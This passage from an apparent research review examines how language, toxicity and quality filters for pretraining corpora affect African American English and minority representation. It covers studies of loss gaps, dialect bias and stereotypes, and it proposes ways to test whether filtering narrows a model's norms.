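A language detector is also a classifier. It learns from labelled samples which words and letter sequences are typical of each language, then estimates the probability that a new text is in English. Unfamiliar spellings and grammar lower that estimate. In *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, Blodgett and O'Connor (2017) argue that a detector makes an error when it rejects AAE, since AAE is a dialect of English, and that training on standard English makes such errors likely. An earlier study, *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016), found that detectors performed worse on AAE tweets than on tweets associated with white speakers. Tweets give a detector little text to work with, so the gap is probably smaller for full web pages.

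The cut-off matters as much as the detector. C4's makers required a probability of 0.99, while *Olmo 3* uses 0.65 and Dolma uses 0.5. A page scored at 0.9 would fail C4's test and pass the other two, though the scores aren't strictly comparable because C4's makers used a different detector. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) justifies a cut-off of 0.65 by saying that pages below it usually contain no natural text.

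Language detectors usually recognize English pages, but the ones they miss are concentrated in certain regions. One detector that Lucy and colleagues tested, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Subject matter explains part of the difference, since 29 percent of the East Asian sites belonged to a single low-scoring topic about equipment and product quality. But all four detectors still gave Asian pages the lowest scores after the researchers controlled for topic and length.

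The researchers read the paragraphs that the detectors had classed as not English and found two reasons for the label. Some were in English but full of names of people, products and places from outside the English-speaking world. Others were in another language, on pages that mixed languages or repeated the same content in translation. Developers usually apply a detector to the whole page, so a Polish translation at the bottom can cause the page's English text to be discarded too. The study probably understates the loss, because it included only pages that fastText, one of the four detectors, had rated as more likely English than not.

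Filters are harder to blame for differences between standard varieties of English. Ziems and colleagues expect filters modelled on Wikipedia to preserve mainly Standard American English, in the third person and a neutral tone. The penalty for "I" and "you" supports their claim about the third person, but the claim about American English has less support. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, compared American and British forms in six corpora and found the American forms more common in all six. But American spellings made up 73 percent of the total in Wikipedia and 75 percent in C4, so selecting pages that resemble Wikipedia would not obviously make a corpus more American.

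### African American English under sixteen filters

Deas and colleagues tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on two equal-sized sets of web texts. A dialect classifier had rated the texts in one set at least 80 percent likely to be African American English (AAE) and those in the other as White-aligned English. Thirteen filters gave the AAE texts lower scores on average. Surprisingly, two of the three exceptions were quality filters whose reference sets included Wikipedia.

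The two exceptions may be due to text about musicians rather than text in AAE. The dialect classifier often mislabels lists of musicians' names as AAE, and Lucy and colleagues found that a Wikipedia-based filter gives pages about music high scores. The test also compared average scores, which don't show how many AAE texts each filter would discard at a real cut-off.

Deas and colleagues also compared how the filters scored different kinds of AAE. Eleven scored transcripts of conversations higher than both tweets and hip hop lyrics. These transcripts are scarce online, so the researchers suggest that the amount of AAE in a corpus may depend more on the choice of sources than on the choice of filter.

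Their comparison of finished corpora suggests that a strict enough filter can still have a large effect. The share of documents classed as AAE ran from 0.18 percent in the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2 down to 0.0009 percent in FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of pages selected for educational value. Those two corpora differ in many ways, so a fairer comparison is with FineWeb, the larger corpus from which FineWeb-Edu was drawn. FineWeb's share was about 0.03 percent, so selecting for educational value cut the share roughly thirtyfold. Some of that drop must come from removing lists of search terms that the classifier had mislabelled as AAE, which no educational filter should keep.

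### Filters for educational value

This kind of filter is now common. FineWeb-Edu's makers asked a large language model to rate sample pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a small model to imitate those ratings across the whole corpus. The usual cut-off is 3. *Apertus* (2025) lists FineWeb-Edu among the training data for a recent open model. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter that scores pages on their suitability for primary and grade school teaching, with a cut-off that tightens during training until only the top 35 percent of pages remain.

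A high score could reflect what a page teaches or how it is written. To separate the two, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, instructing it to change the presentation but keep the information. They then scored both versions. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's filter rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Between 5 and 7 percent of pages, depending on the filter, failed originally but passed after rewriting. Scores rose in all 26 subject areas they examined.

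This is stronger evidence about style than the school newspapers provide, because the content stays roughly constant. But the filters classified most pages the same way in both versions, which suggests that style is not the main thing they measure. The rewriting model may also have made some pages clearer, which would justify part of the higher score.

Some developers also rewrite low-quality text in this style to improve it, though according to Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, earlier projects did so only with text that had already been filtered. Rewriting keeps a page's information but not the writer's phrasing, so a corpus built this way could contain a lot of information about a community but almost nothing in its own words.

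### Better benchmark scores, but in which English?

Developers defend quality filters by their results. Brown and colleagues report that their filter improved predictions on a range of texts from outside the training data. Current practice is similar. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes reading the 25 highest- and lowest-ranked samples to check that the ranking looks sensible, then training a small model on the filtered text and testing it on benchmarks.

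Stricter filtering does not always improve performance on benchmark tasks. Gao (*An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, 2021) trained models on equal amounts of text, filtered with GPT-3's rule at six levels of strictness (α from 1 to 8). Gururangan and colleagues cite the result as showing that aggressive filtering makes models worse at these tasks. GPT-3 used α = 9, which is stricter than any of the six, though Gao used a different classifier.

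Critics also object to the benchmarks. Deas and colleagues point out that popular ones draw on academic exams and video captions, which are unlikely to contain AAE. A filter could delete every AAE document in a corpus without lowering a model's score on such tests. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026), an audit of web text, found text for every combination of region and cultural topic it examined but no benchmark for 21 percent of them, so developers who choose filters by benchmark scores can't see what they lose in those areas.

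This reply shows that the benefits are unproven for some users, but it doesn't show that those users are worse off. An AAE speaker who wants help with chemistry benefits from a model trained on more chemistry. Deas and colleagues also cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that reply in mainstream English. These users may care more about whether a model understands AAE than whether it writes it. Standard benchmarks don't measure either ability.

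### Proposed remedies

Gururangan and colleagues want developers to document why they include or exclude text, to examine what their filters remove, and to run standard checks for prominent biases. They also suggest using subtler exclusion rules, including a wider range of genres, and deliberately collecting text from people whom current corpora under-represent. Their most radical suggestion is to give up the idea of a general-purpose corpus and choose text to suit each use.

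Their own results suggest that including a wider range of genres would change more than correcting for geography, because topic and style affect scores far more than place does. Deliberately collecting writing also raises the problem of consent. Lucy and colleagues note that some people would prefer to keep their writing out of training data, and Deas and colleagues warn that gathering more AAE without its speakers' involvement could put their privacy at risk. Gururangan and colleagues neither released the school newspaper articles they had collected nor trained a model on them, because the writers were minors who had not agreed to take part.

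## Whether a narrower corpus makes a narrower model

The third premise is that a model trained on filtered text learns narrower norms. To test it, researchers would have to train two models with the same design and number of training steps, one on text passed through a single filter and the other on the same text unfiltered. They would then compare how well each model handles the language the filter removed and what its output presents as normal.

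Ideally, researchers comparing models trained on filtered and unfiltered corpora would also train a third model on a corpus cut at random to the same size as the filtered one. Filtering makes a corpus smaller as well as narrower, and a model might do worse simply because it has learned from fewer documents. The third model would separate the two effects.

Corpus audits usually don't test how filtering affects trained models, probably because of the cost. Stranisci and Hardmeier, for example, leave this to future work. Studies that do train models on filtered text often don't test them for bias. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), which studies quality filters for German text, leaves bias testing to future work.

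### A correlation in C4

Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a model trained on it. They gave UnifiedQA, a version of T5 tuned to answer questions, 294,000 questions, each naming people of two ethnicities. In one, an Arab woman and a Jewish woman are in the same class, and the model is asked which was a bad driver. Of the 15 ethnicities tested, "Jewish" and "Arab" had results among the most lopsided. The model tended to pick "Jewish" for good traits and "Arab" for bad ones. C4 has a similar skew. In paragraphs that mention "Jewish", 73.2 percent of the words with a positive or negative tone were positive, compared with 65.7 percent for "Arab".

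The match is suggestive, but Dodge and colleagues say they have not shown a causal link. UnifiedQA also learned from question-answering datasets, which could have contributed to the bias. Both percentages come from the filtered corpus, so the comparison can't show whether or how the blocklist changed the gap.

The choice of websites may matter more here than the choice of words to block. In C4's *New York Times* articles the gap was 4.5 points instead of 7.5, and in its Al Jazeera articles there was none.

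The same paper claims that models will perform poorly on text from and about minorities as "a direct consequence" of removing such text. This is the performance part of the third premise, and the paper doesn't test it.

### Models trained on text filtered for toxicity

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, came much closer to the ideal test. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) on C4, and three more on versions of C4 without the documents that got high scores from Perspective, the toxicity classifier. The mildest filter kept 85 percent of the documents, the next 57 percent and the strictest 22 percent. All four models trained for the same number of steps.

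The team then measured each model's loss on several kinds of text. Loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower is better, and a rise of 0.7 means the model typically gives the right token about half the probability it did before.

Filtering raised the loss on every kind of text tested. The loss rose more on tweets in African American English (AAE) than on White-aligned tweets, more on Wikipedia sentences about actresses than on those about actors, and more on sentences about minority ethnic groups than on those about European Americans.

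The result for actors is the most convincing. The model trained on ordinary C4 predicted both kinds of sentence almost equally well, with a loss of 3.414 for women and 3.412 for men, so filtering created the gap. Among the ethnic groups, text about Hispanic Americans had been the easiest to predict, and its loss rose the most. For AAE, filtering widened an existing gap, since the model trained on ordinary C4 had a loss of 5.53 on AAE tweets and 4.77 on White-aligned ones.

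The smaller corpus might explain this, but the experiment had no randomly reduced corpus for comparison. It did include a smaller model, with 417 million parameters, trained on ordinary C4, and that model's overall loss was about the same as the strictly filtered model's.

| Model | Loss on least toxic documents | Loss on most toxic documents |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters, ordinary C4 | 2.30 | 2.62 |
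| 1.4 billion parameters, strictest filter | 2.47 | 3.52 |
| 417 million parameters, ordinary C4 | 2.55 | 2.91 |

The smaller model did worse on both kinds of document by similar amounts, while the filtered model did much worse on the kind it had not seen, so filtering did not just weaken the model overall. The table sorts documents by toxicity, not by group, so it supports the findings about groups only indirectly.

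Two features of the experiment limit how directly its results apply to real corpora. The filters were far stricter than developers would normally use. Only about 0.6 percent of C4's documents score 0.5 or more for toxicity, yet even the mildest filter removed 15 percent. All four models were also trained on text that had already passed C4's blocklist, so the experiment shows only the effect of adding a toxicity classifier to the blocklist.

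Strict filtering apparently also benefited AAE speakers by making the model less abusive in response to AAE, although it made the model worse at predicting the dialect. When the team used AAE tweets as prompts, human raters gave the original model's continuations an average toxicity of 0.11 and the strictly filtered model's 0.02. For White-aligned prompts, the average fell from 0.10 to 0.04. These numbers are rough because each combination had only 100 samples.

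Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, but mostly without changing the training data. They tried four ways of making GPT-2 medium, a model with about 350 million parameters, less toxic. Three change how the finished model picks its words, and the fourth trains it further on non-toxic comments after pretraining.

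The paper's largest effects come from methods that act on word choice, so they are not evidence about filtering a corpus. With one method, the model's perplexity (the exponential of its loss) rose by a factor of 2.1 on harmless White-aligned tweets and 4.3 on harmless tweets that mention minorities. With another, at its strongest setting, perplexity on AAE reached almost 400 times that on White-aligned English.

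The further training still showed the same pattern as the other methods. Human judges found the resulting model's writing no less fluent than the original's, but its text was more likely to go off topic when the prompt was in AAE. All four methods depend on labeled data, and Xu and colleagues attribute the problem to the same kind of biased labels that distort toxicity classifiers. If they are right, a filter applied before pretraining would pass on the bias too.

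### What a model learns from toxic text

For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on different selections of text. Unlike Welbl's team, they started from a version of C4 that hadn't been filtered with its word blocklist, so they could test the blocklist as well as Perspective. The table gives changes relative to the model trained on all the text.

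| What the team removed from C4 | Data kept | Recognising toxic text | Producing toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents with a word on C4's list | 78.6% | −1.8% | −25.6% |
| Documents scoring above 0.7 on Perspective | 85.8% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Documents scoring above 0.3 on Perspective | 60.8% | −5.2% | −52.1% |
| The least toxic documents | 92.2% | +1.4% | +15.6% |

The word list reduced toxic output, but it removed 50% more text than Perspective with a cut-off of 0.7, for nearly the same reduction. Developers could therefore make their models less abusive while deleting less text.

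On prompts about gender, race and religion chosen to draw out hostile replies, the share of toxic continuations fell from 3.9 to 2.3 percent with the word list. This counts against a simple version of the third premise, in which filtering makes models worse for minorities in every respect. However, the measurement relies on Perspective, which Welbl and colleagues found becomes unreliable after strong filtering, when human raters disagreed with most of its high scores. Of the strictest model's continuations that Perspective scored above 0.5, 30.2 percent contained the word "gay".

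As the recognition column shows, a model trained on less abusive text is worse at identifying abuse, even after extra training on that task. The drop in recognition from word-list filtering is small, and Longpre and colleagues trained each version only once. But recognition got worse with each stricter cut-off, both in C4 and in a second corpus, so the effect is probably real. The effect matters to the groups that filters are supposed to protect, because platforms use language models to find hate speech.

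Longpre and colleagues conclude that developers should prioritise the model's ability to recognise toxic text during pretraining and deal with toxic output by other means. This is a reason to label toxic text rather than delete it. But a developer who keeps the text has to rely on later training to prevent the model from imitating it.

By contrast, quality filters, which removed the text least like Wikipedia and books, made models better at most question-answering tasks but also raised toxic output by 7 to 11 percent. One likely reason is that books contain strong language and sex scenes. None of the tests covered dialect or what the models treat as normal, so the study doesn't show whether quality filters, which remove far more text than word lists do, have the effects critics expect.

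### Larger models

All these models are small by current standards, and more recent evidence suggests that large models need filters less. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri and Duchi (2026) studied training on limited text and found that, with enough computing power, models did best with no filter. Large models even benefited from text that a quality filter would reject. This weakens the usual defence of quality filters, though it doesn't show that the filters make models narrower. *Repetition over Diversity* supports strict filtering for German at a smaller scale, but leaves open whether the advantage would last in much larger models.

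Scale may also matter more for some harms than for others. If AAE made up 0.03 percent of a corpus of ten trillion tokens, a model would still train on three billion tokens of it, which may be enough to learn to understand it. The model's default output probably depends more on each language variety's share of the corpus than on its number of tokens, and a larger corpus filtered the same way doesn't change those shares.

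Developers also cannot assume that later training will make up for what pretraining left out. In a parallel case, Longpre and colleagues varied the age of the pretraining text and found that models did worse on tasks from a different period, even after fine-tuning on examples from that period.

### Dialect gaps that filters may not have caused

Current models still handle AAE less well than Standard American English. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gave models the same reasoning problems in both dialects. Every model family did worse on the AAE versions, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In nine open models that had only been pretrained, the average loss was 0.56 higher for AAE, so the probability they gave the correct next token was, on average, a little over half what it was for Standard American English.

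Yang looked for the cause at several stages:

- **Tokenization.** AAE tweets needed about 0.07 more tokens per word than their standard equivalents. But when Yang made nine models that had been tuned to follow instructions read one character at a time, the accuracy gap widened in five and narrowed in four, so the way models split words can't be the whole explanation.
- **Pretraining.** A gradient is the direction in which a piece of text would push a model's parameters during training. Two versions of one problem should push in similar directions. In fact their gradients had an average similarity of 0.35, compared with 0.57 for two unrelated problems in standard English. Deleting 15 percent of the characters from a standard text had about as much effect as rewriting it in AAE.
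- **Reward models.** These are models that score a chatbot's answers during later training. Yang cites earlier research by Mire and colleagues that found dialect bias in them, but the ten reward models in Yang's own tests had no consistent preference. On average they favoured standard English in algorithm problems and AAE in logic and planning problems.

These results show that the disadvantage is real and appears at more than one stage, but not that filters caused it. Yang trained no models, and AAE made up only about 0.11 percent of C4 documents even before the blocklist. A model trained on the raw web might well have most of the same gaps. The problems are also formal exercises in mathematics and logic, which people rarely write in AAE, so part of the difference may come from the unusual combination of dialect and genre.

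Nayeem and Rafiei found that American forms outnumber British ones. This skew between two standard varieties could also come from either a filter or simply the number of Americans online, and counting words in a corpus cannot distinguish between these causes.

### Stereotypes about speakers

A model can understand a dialect and still associate its speakers with unflattering traits. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions of Large Language Models*, gave ten open models 260 statements, each in four varieties of English, and measured the probability each model assigned to flattering and unflattering adjectives for the speaker as a tenant, neighbour or roommate. The four versions of each statement had the same meaning, so any difference in the probabilities came from the variety of English.

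All ten models associated AAE and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than they did Standard American English. Nigerian Standard English, the variety used in schools and offices, did better than the American standard when the speaker was a prospective tenant, but lost that advantage as the relationship became more personal. Since both Nigerian varieties indicate the same nationality, the models seem to respond to a variety's prestige as well as to the speaker's origin. One weakness is that a language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, though two native speakers checked them.

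Filtering could strengthen or weaken such stereotypes. Deleting AAE text removes what its speakers write about themselves, which might make a model's associations worse, while deleting abuse of Black people might improve them. Abdullah and Orji plausibly attribute the bias to web text that over-represents dominant groups, but they tested finished models and did not vary the training text.

Later stages make it even harder to infer the effects of pretraining data from a chatbot's behaviour. Abdullah and Orji cite earlier research in which training on human feedback made models more favourable to Black people when race was mentioned openly, but left their reactions to AAE as negative as before. Stranisci and colleagues found that two of the three guardrails they tested agreed moderately with C4's word list (kappa of about 0.5). So if a chatbot avoids talking about gay people, the cause could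 be a guardrail rather than the pretraining corpus.

### Testing for exclusionary norms

Most of the experiments above measured performance gaps, and none tested how a model defines a family. A model can predict text about same-sex parents well yet never mention them unless they appear in the prompt.

A large gap in loss is good evidence of bias, but Welbl and colleagues explain why a small gap is not evidence that bias is absent. If filtering made a model 100 times less likely to produce any given 100-token passage about same-sex parents, the model would almost never write about them. Yet its loss on such a passage would rise by only ln(100) ÷ 100, or about 0.05 per token, because loss averages the drop in log-probability over all 100 tokens.

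The closest thing to a test of norms in this literature is a 2024 study of dialect, described by Abdullah and Orji. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 replied mostly in Standard American English, whichever of ten varieties the user wrote in. The models evidently default to that variety, but this is weaker than treating the others as incorrect, and some users may prefer replies in Standard American English.

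A simple, direct test would be to ask two matched models what a family is, several thousand times each, and count the answers that allow for same-sex couples. Suppose 10 percent of the passages about families in a corpus include such couples, and a model's answers follow the same proportions. If a filter removes 13 percent of those passages and 8 percent of the others, the share falls to 9.5 percent, and detecting the change reliably would take more than 50,000 answers from each model. If it removes 42 and 6 percent, roughly the blocklist's rates for documents classed as AAE and White-aligned English, the share falls to 6.4 percent, and about 900 answers from each model would be enough.

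Small changes in probability can still matter, because many systems exclude unlikely words when generating text. Welbl and colleagues sampled only from the most likely tokens that together make up 90 percent of the probability. If a sentence has only two possible continuations, the rarer one can appear under this rule when its probability is 10.5 percent, but not when it is 9.9 percent. The test should therefore use the same sampling settings as the product. Developers who already train small models on filtered and unfiltered text to compare benchmark scores could run the test on those models at little extra cost.
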